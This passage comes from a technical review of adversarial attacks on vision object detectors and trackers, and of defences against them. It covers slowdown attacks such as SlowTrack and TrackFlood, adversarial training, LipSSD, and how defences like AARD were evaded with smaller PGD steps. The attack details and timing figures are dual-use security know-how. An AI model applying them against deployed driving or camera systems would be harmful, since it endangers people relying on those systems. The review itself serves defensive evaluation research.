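The results for universal perturbations also vary between training runs. A second perturbation for RT-DETR, trained with the same budget and tested on the same frames, raised the detection count to 36.8, compared with 65.4 for the first.

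*TrackFlood* describes the per-frame attack as stronger than the universal one, but its tables cover only universal perturbations. In one example frame, apparently attacked with its own perturbation, YOLO26's detections rose from 7 to 40, whereas the universal perturbation raised the average from 6.0 to 9.1. This suggests a large gap between the two attacks, although one frame is not enough to establish its size.

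The attack would slow some deployed systems less. Many false boxes had labels such as "chair" or "umbrella", and a driving system could discard those boxes before tracking. In the tests, the detector and the tracker also ran one after the other. If they run in parallel on successive frames, the slower one determines the frame rate. RT-DETR takes about 14 ms, so a tracker that slows from 3 to 7 ms would not lower the frame rate.

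### A defence that restores speed but not sight

Delays are much longer in *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study by four of the five researchers behind *TrackFlood*. *TrackShield* defends ByteTrack against SlowTrack, an earlier attack on trackers. The version of SlowTrack it tests takes 220 gradient steps for each pair of frames and has no perturbation budget. At 9 ms per step, this would take about two seconds per pair. The researchers generated the altered frames from recorded street scenes and then played them to the system.

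SlowTrack exploits the tracker's memory. ByteTrack keeps a lost object for 30 frames in case it reappears, so false tracks accumulate even if the detector limits the number of boxes per frame. The defence has three parts:

- When the tracker's workload looks abnormal, it accepts at most 15 new tracks per frame.
- If the abnormal workload persists, it deletes tracks that are new or poorly supported.
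- At all times, it limits how many tracks and detections enter each matching stage. In the main timing test, these limits allowed at most 564 pairs per frame.

The results below are for one sequence. The last two rows come from a separate accuracy test with different detector thresholds.

| Measure | No attack or defence | Attack, no defence | Attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tracks held | 20.5 | 1,677.7 | 1.8 |
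| Average tracking time | 3.27 ms | 139.90 ms | 6.27 ms |
| Whole-frame time, 99th percentile | 41.4 ms | 190.9 ms | 48.8 ms |
| Frames that took over 50 ms | 0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Real objects missed, out of 12,075 | 3,860 | 8,263 | 12,047 |
| False objects reported | 1,175 | 189,508 | 36 |

The deadline was set at 50 ms because the system exceeded 33 ms even without an attack. The undefended delay of 190.9 ms is serious because a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.7 metres in that time.

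The defence brought the system almost back to its normal speed, but the system then missed 99.8% of the real objects, partly because the defence deletes every new track, real or false, while the alarm lasts. Gu and colleagues present this as acceptable for a defence meant to protect availability, because prompt output, even if poor, gives backup systems a chance to react. A vehicle without backup systems would therefore gain little from the defence.

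SlowTrack increased tracking time by about 137 ms, compared with at most 3.7 ms for the universal perturbations at 8/255. This is weak evidence that repeated steps help, because SlowTrack could change pixels without limit and the experiments used different detectors and scenes. SlowTrack also failed on one of seven sequences, where the number of tracks rose only 1.2-fold.

### Testing fewer frames

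Another way to save time is to skip most frames, as *DDSA* (Hu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes for robustness testing. The method scores each image by the importance of its predicted class, the model's confidence and the stability of the prediction over several runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. It attacks only images that score above a threshold, and changes only the pixels that most influence the prediction.

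This reduced testing time by 80% to 97%. The experiments used image classifiers and simulated streams of 30,000 images, without a detector or a live camera.

Attacking only selected frames reduces the total workload, but not the time needed for each attacked frame. If a tester selects one frame in ten and spends 93 ms on it, the average is 9.3 ms per frame, but the selected frame still takes 93 ms. That is fine for an overnight test but too slow for a live deadline. Even the FGSM-based variant needs more than one backward pass per selected image, because Integrated Gradients, the technique that finds the influential pixels, combines gradients from several versions of the image.

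Restricting which pixels could be changed hurt the single-step attack, FGSM, more on CIFAR-10 and the iterative attack, PGD, more on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, limiting the attacks to 40% of the pixels reduced FGSM's success rate from 84.4% to 76.1% and ten-step PGD's from 98.8% to 94.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, FGSM's success rate fell by about 2 percentage points and ten-step PGD's by almost 6.

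### Three meanings of "real-time"

Researchers call an attack real-time in three situations. In the first, the attacker computes a new perturbation while the camera is running, using gradient steps or a trained generator. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (2026) uses a generator to control infrared lights in the interval between two frames, which is 30 ms or less. A slow search supplies the generator's training examples beforehand, and the live stage computes no gradients. The target network estimates motion between frames, so the result does not directly apply to object detectors.

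An attacker can also compute the perturbation offline and only add it to live frames, which is why Chow and colleagues describe their universal attack as needing almost no online computation. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström built a device that adds such a perturbation to the images from a USB camera, but their measurements come from simulated driving videos. A perturbation trained on one simulated map produced an average of 346 boxes per image on that map and between 25 and 100 on six others.

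In the third, "real-time" or "video" refers only to recorded footage. Liang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking*, trained a generator that needs 10 ms per frame, close to UEA's original figure. That is fast enough for live use in principle, but they tested it on benchmark videos. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) optimises one perturbation over all the frames of a clip, so the attack cannot compute it until the whole clip has been filmed.

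| Study | When the attacker computes the perturbation | Test material | Access assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Detection* | Live | Still images and a live demonstration | Detector weights and a robot's internal image messages |
| Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, universal attack | Offline | Simulated driving videos and a hardware demonstration | Detector weights and the camera's connection |
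| *TrackFlood*, universal attack | Offline | Recorded driving videos | Detector weights and the pixels between camera and detector |
| *TrackShield*, attack tested | Offline | Recorded street scenes | Detector weights and the video frames |
| Hasan and colleagues, object removal | Frame by frame | Recorded traffic video | The roadside computer or its video stream, but no weights |

### Access to the camera stream

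All five studies in the table assume that the attacker can change the image between the camera and the detector. The timing results apply only to attackers who have this access, and none of the studies measures how often attackers gain it in deployed systems. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström chose to attack the camera connection because they consider a vehicle's operating system hard to break into.

An attacker who can rewrite every frame also has simpler options. They could hold frames back, which would delay the system without computing gradients, or replay an old view of an empty road. A small perturbation may be harder to notice than either, but that depends on checks that the timing experiments did not include.

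Four of the five attacks also require the detector's weights. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström point out that systems often resize and process images before detection, so a perturbation added at the camera must still work after those changes.

The infrared attack needs no access to the video stream because it changes the light in the scene. But its developers trained it in a setting identical to the one they attacked, and kept the target object still during training to give the search enough time.

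## Evidence from training and testing defended detectors

An attacker on live video may have time for only a step or two per frame, but researchers testing a defence have no such deadline. They also have a reason to iterate, because a detector is only as robust as its worst result within the perturbation budget. If its mAP is 50% under FGSM and 10% under PGD, perturbations exist that reduce it to 10% and FGSM failed to find them, so a failed attack is little evidence that a detector is robust.

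### A loss that is flat at the image and steep nearby

Some defences make matters worse through gradient masking. The input gradient stops leading attackers to damaging perturbations, although these still exist.

Suppose a detector finds a car with probability $p$, and the attacker tries to raise the loss $-\log p$ by brightening one black pixel by $a$, which can be anything from 0 to 0.1. Let the loss be

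$$L(a) = 0.2 + 0.1a + 8000\,a^2(0.1 - a)$$

At the original image the loss is 0.2, so $p$ is 0.82. The slope there is 0.1, but at $a = 0.03$ it is 26.5. FGSM uses the whole budget in one step and reaches $a = 0.1$, where the loss is 0.21 and the detector still finds the car with a probability of 0.81. PGD with steps of 0.02 reaches $a = 0.06$ after three steps. The loss there is 1.36 and the probability is 0.26, so with a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses the car.

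More steps don't help if each one is too long. With steps of 0.1, PGD moves to $a = 0.1$, where the slope is steeply downward, so it returns to 0 and keeps alternating between these two harmless points, although a single step of 0.05 would hide the car. If the slope at the original image were exactly zero, PGD would never leave it, which is one reason to also start the attack from random points.

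### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training, the most common defence, trains the detector on attacked images:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part looks for the most damaging perturbation, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to withstand it. Because the weights keep changing, the attack normally has to run again at every update. An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass. FGSM adds one more of each, which doubles the computation, while ten-step PGD raises it to about eleven times that of an ordinary update. Single-step examples are attractive because they need less computation, as Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) also note in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*.

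"Free" adversarial training requires even less computation. It uses the gradients from a single backward pass to update both the weights and the pixels. It trains on each batch of images $m$ times in a row, refining the perturbation each time, and divides the number of passes through the dataset by $m$. This keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, compared free training with ten-step PGD training on a Faster R-CNN. They used PASCAL VOC images and tested with 20-step PGD against the classification loss.

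| Training | mAP on clean images, % | mAP under attack, % |
|---|---|---|
| Free, $m = 2$ | 75.7 | 25.7 |
| Free, $m = 4$ | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Free, $m = 6$ | 64.7 | 31.1 |
| Ten-step PGD | 68.9 | 32.4 |

With $m = 4$, the method that used less compute matched the one that used more. Each update to the perturbation during training was a step the size of the full budget, so the detector learned to resist an attack with smaller steps than any it had trained on. However, it had a head start because its backbone had already been adversarially trained as a classifier, apparently with three-step PGD.

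### Two early defences for SSD

Zhang and Wang presented their 2019 method as a first attempt to make detectors robust by adversarial training. The method picks a random starting point within a budget of 8 levels, takes one FGSM step from that point against each task loss, and trains on the more damaging result.

They tested the resulting SSD with multi-step attacks, using 20 PGD steps where they specify the number. On VOC, an undefended SSD's mAP fell from 72.1% on clean images to 1.5% under the classification attack and 0.0% under the localisation attack. The defended SSD scored 29.1% and 31.9% under the same attacks, but only 48.0% on clean images. In a separate test, versions trained against only one of the two losses kept fairly stable scores as the number of attack steps grew, while the undefended detector's score approached zero.

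Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, changed the loss used to generate the training images. In a photograph of nine people and one dog, the people account for most of the ordinary loss, so an attack may leave the dog almost untouched. Their class-wise method averages the loss within each class first, so that the dog counts as much as all the people together, and caps each object's loss so that no single object dominates. They trained with ten-step PGD and also offered a version based on free training.

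Their tests include FGSM and ten-step PGD on the same detectors. The table gives mAP in per cent. Both attacks target the classification loss with a budget of 8.

| SSD trained with | VOC, clean | VOC, FGSM | VOC, PGD | COCO, clean | COCO, FGSM | COCO, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 75.2 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 45.1 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| Zhang and Wang's method, fast version | 46.6 | 31.1 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 16.7 | 13.0 |
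| Caps on the two task losses | 43.0 | 30.0 | 21.8 | 18.2 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| Caps on each object's losses | 51.8 | 32.7 | 22.9 | 21.1 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Class-wise method | 51.3 | 32.5 | 22.4 | 23.7 | 16.8 | 14.2 |

FGSM and PGD rank the five detectors in the same order on VOC but not on COCO. On COCO, the undefended detector scored slightly higher under FGSM than two of the defended ones, which on its own would suggest that these two defences were useless. Under PGD, however, both defended detectors kept more than three times as much mAP as the undefended one. The FGSM result is misleading because most of the accuracy that FGSM removed from the undefended detector was clean accuracy that the defended detectors had already lost in training.

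Measured robustness also depends on how the attack is implemented. An undefended SSD kept 29.1% under Chen and colleagues' adaptation of DAG, while a similar undefended SSD kept 0.3% in Zhang and Wang's test. An evaluator who used only the weaker version of DAG would overrate almost any defence.

### The 2023 re-evaluation

Li and colleagues argue that earlier papers created "a false sense of security" by testing only with FGSM and a mild form of PGD whose step size equalled the whole budget. With a budget of 8, a pixel that starts at its original value can change only by −8, 0 or 8 levels, however many steps the attack takes. This is the attack that alternated between two harmless points in the car example.

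They kept the budget at 8 and ran 20 steps of 2 levels each, after finding that a step size of a quarter of the budget worked better than a tenth, a half or all of it. The table shows results for SSD on VOC under the classification attack. AARD, a defence from 2022, includes a discriminator network that distinguishes attacked images from clean ones and adapts the detector accordingly.

| Defence | mAP reported originally, % | mAP in the re-evaluation, % | Same trained detector? |
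|---|---|---|---|
| AARD | 41.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Zhang and Wang | 29.1 | 19.6 | No, retrained |
| Class-wise method | 22.4 | 21.0 | No, retrained |
| None | | 1.3 | |

Li and colleagues retested AARD with the released code and weights, changing only the step size. With smaller steps, AARD's apparent robustness vanished, and it became less robust than the undefended detector. They found that the discriminator recognised large perturbations but that several small updates could evade it. Since the number of steps stayed the same, the original test failed because its steps were too large, not because there were too few.

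The other two defences still scored far above the undefended detector. Their before and after figures are not directly comparable, because retraining also changed their clean accuracy (Zhang and Wang's method rose from 48.0% to 55.3%). But they no longer had a clear advantage over the obvious alternative, plain adversarial training on the detector's ordinary loss, which scored 20.7%, about the same as either.

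Li and colleagues achieved a larger gain by starting from a backbone that had already been adversarially trained on a large classification dataset, and adjusting the optimiser and learning rate to preserve it. With plain adversarial training, this change raised Faster R-CNN's accuracy under attack from 19.0% to 32.2% and its clean accuracy from 58.5% to 69.7%. On COCO with a budget of 4, the same recipe gave between 25% and 28% under attack for Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector FCOS and the transformer DN-DETR, compared with at most 1.4% for any of the three without a defence.

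### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on single-step examples may suddenly lose all resistance to PGD while its accuracy under FGSM jumps, as in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this as overfitting to the weak attack rather than to the training images, and reports that it occurred around the 13th pass through the data. In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021), the collapse came after 19 passes through CIFAR-10, and training on multi-step examples avoided it.

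*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers the explanation that the network learns to recognise the perturbation itself. This can work because FGSM computes the perturbation from the correct label, so its pattern may reveal that label. Parts of the network that recognise the pattern become dominant, and parts that respond to the picture weaken. The shortcut fails against PGD because its perturbations have a different pattern.

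The result is unintended gradient masking. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) reports that, during single-step training on handwritten digits, the attack soon stopped producing adversarial examples that challenged the network.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found that larger step sizes made the training attack stronger and the classifier more robust up to a point, beyond which accuracy under PGD fell to nearly 0%. Images with large gradients were the most likely to trigger this collapse. Training on them alone caused it at step sizes of 15/255 and 18/255, while training on images with small gradients did not. The paper therefore adapts the step size to each image. In 2022, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues still called the mechanisms behind this kind of collapse "poorly understood".

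All these experiments used classifiers. A brief literature search for collapse in detectors found only classifier papers, the latest from 2023, so newer reports may exist. Indirect evidence suggests that collapse is not inevitable in detectors. Zhang and Wang trained on single-step attacks for more than 150 passes through the VOC training images, far longer than the classifiers took to collapse, and saw no sudden failure under PGD. Their tests may have used the coarse step size, but a retrained version still scored 19.6% when re-evaluated with smaller steps, while a collapsed detector would have scored close to zero.

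*LipSSD* also retested Zhang and Wang's method, applying it to SSD with a Euclidean budget and attacking the result with 40-step PGD. The trained detector kept 16.8% under the classification attack, compared with 0.8% for the undefended one. The two retests are evidence about single-step training only if both groups kept the original single step per loss. The random starting point and the choice between two losses may also have protected the detector by making the perturbation harder to predict, so plain FGSM training of a detector could still collapse.

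### Which attacks make the best training images?

Winter and colleagues instead trained on images from recent, slow attacks. They fine-tuned a COCO-trained YOLOv3 for 50 epochs on attacked VOC images. The table gives the detector's mAP in per cent on clean images and under four attacks.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | OSFD | EBAD, $\epsilon = 50$ | CAA, $\epsilon = 30$ | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
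| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 63.9 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 27.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 73.0 |
| EBAD, $\epsilon = 50$ | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 69.6 | 67.4 |

The mixture of OSFD and EBAD gave the best overall protection. OSFD causes errors of every kind and EBAD changes labels, so training on each adds protection that the other does not provide. Compared with OSFD alone, the mixture scored 11 points higher against EBAD and half a point lower on clean images. Mixing clean images with the attacked ones weakened protection much more than it improved results on clean images. When only a quarter of the training images came from CAA, mAP under OSFD was 23.0% instead of 53.0%, while mAP on clean images was about 2 points higher.

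The detector trained on Phantom Sponges, the universal perturbation, learned to cope with that pattern but was much less protected against the other attacks, as one would expect when every image has the same pattern.

The researchers do not state in the main text whether they recomputed the test attacks on each retrained detector, and some results suggest that they did not. The detector trained on OSFD scored 73.9% on images attacked by CAA with $\epsilon = 10$, slightly more than its 73.5% on clean images. An attack computed on that detector is unlikely to have improved its accuracy. If the test images were instead computed on the original YOLOv3, the high scores show resistance to transferred attacks, and a new white-box attack might do far more damage.

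At the average times Winter and colleagues report, 44 seconds per image for OSFD and 17 for EBAD, generating the mixture for VOC's 5,011 training images would take about 52 hours. That is manageable once, but repeating it for all 50 epochs would take more than 100 days on one graphics processor. The experiment did not include training images from FGSM or any other single-step gradient attack, so it does not measure the benefit of the extra time.

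### Limiting the slope everywhere

*LipSSD* (July 2026) builds robustness into the network instead of training on attacks. It constrains most of SSD's layers so that their output cannot change much faster than their input. For a network $g$ with Lipschitz constant $K$,

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le K\|\delta\|_2$$

In the car example, such a limit would rule out the steep section of the curve as well as flatten the part around the original image. The guarantee does not cover the whole detector, because the layers that predict box positions remain unconstrained.

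All the attacks in the study are iterative. PGD runs for 40 steps, TOG for 50 and DAG for 100, which is enough to use the full budget on every model. On VOC, with a Euclidean budget of 3, the classification attack reduced accuracy to 1.8% for the standard SSD and 16.6% for LipSSD. On clean images, LipSSD reached 56.6%, against 78.7% for the standard SSD. On the driving dataset KITTI, with a budget of 1, LipSSD kept 65.3% accuracy under attack, against 22.9% for the standard SSD, and its clean accuracy was only 3 points lower.

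These budgets are small. Spread over a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels, a Euclidean budget of 3 is an average change of about 1.5 brightness levels. The KITTI budget, spread over much larger images, is an average change of about 0.14 levels. The scores are therefore not comparable with those at a maximum change of 8 levels. The study also reports no single-step test, so the scores don't show how LipSSD performs against a single-step attack.

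### Defences tried on one attack

*A Multi-Scale Isolation Forest Approach for Real-Time Detection and Filtering* (Abhulimhen, Begashaw and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter designed only for FGSM. The filter flags suspicious video frames using an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits data at random and treats items isolated after few splits as anomalies.

On 10,000 original images and 50,000 FGSM versions, it caught 94.3% of the attacked images at a perturbation budget of 0.01 and 99.8% at 0.2. In a 20-second video, it flagged all 77 attacked frames and 13 of the 122 clean ones. At that rate, it would raise about three false alarms per second on clean video recorded at 30 frames per second.

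The study tested only FGSM and leaves iterative and black-box attacks to future work. It also used no object detector, since the gradients came from a ResNet-50 classifier. FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly the full budget, which is a distinctive signature, whereas PGD can change many pixels by less. AARD's discriminator failed when the attack changed in this way, so the filter's high accuracy on FGSM is no reason to expect it to catch PGD.

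In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the YOLOv5 detector, but only with Perlin noise, a computer-generated texture that requires no gradient. The noise lowered mAP, averaged over IoU levels, from 28.9% to 16.4%. Cleaning the images with a small neural network raised it to 17.0%, recovering about a twentieth of the loss. The researchers list FGSM and PGD among the attacks that still need testing.

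### Where single-step tests remain useful

A properly run PGD attack should do at least as much damage as FGSM, so a detector's FGSM score is in practice an upper limit on its PGD score. A single-step test can therefore rule out candidate defences with little compute, but it cannot confirm that one works.

In the COCO results of Chen and colleagues, this could save three of the five PGD tests. An evaluator would run FGSM on all five detectors and then PGD on the one with the highest score, the class-wise detector, which keeps 14.2% under PGD. Three of the others already scored below 14.2% under FGSM, so they cannot overtake it. Only the fast version of Zhang and Wang's method, at 16.7% under FGSM, still needs a PGD test. On VOC this would save only one test, because the FGSM scores rule out only the undefended detector.

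FGSM accuracy is also a dangerous basis for choosing among checkpoints from single-step training. It rises when catastrophic overfitting occurs, so selecting the checkpoint with the highest FGSM accuracy would favour one whose robustness to PGD has collapsed. A short PGD run on a few images after each epoch would reveal the problem.

Single-pass attacks can also be useful on large test sets. *LipSSD* also covers LARD, a runway-detection dataset with about 52,000 test images, but it tested robustness on only 1,000 of them because attacks at high resolution take so much computation. Forty PGD steps on 1,000 images take 40,000 gradient computations, and one FGSM step on every image would take about 52,000. The smaller PGD test is better for an overall score, because if the detector finds about half the runways, a random sample of 1,000 gives that share to within about 3 percentage points. The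 full FGSM run would be more useful for finding rare failures, such as a runway or viewing angle that appears in only a few dozen images. The evaluator could then attack those images with PGD.
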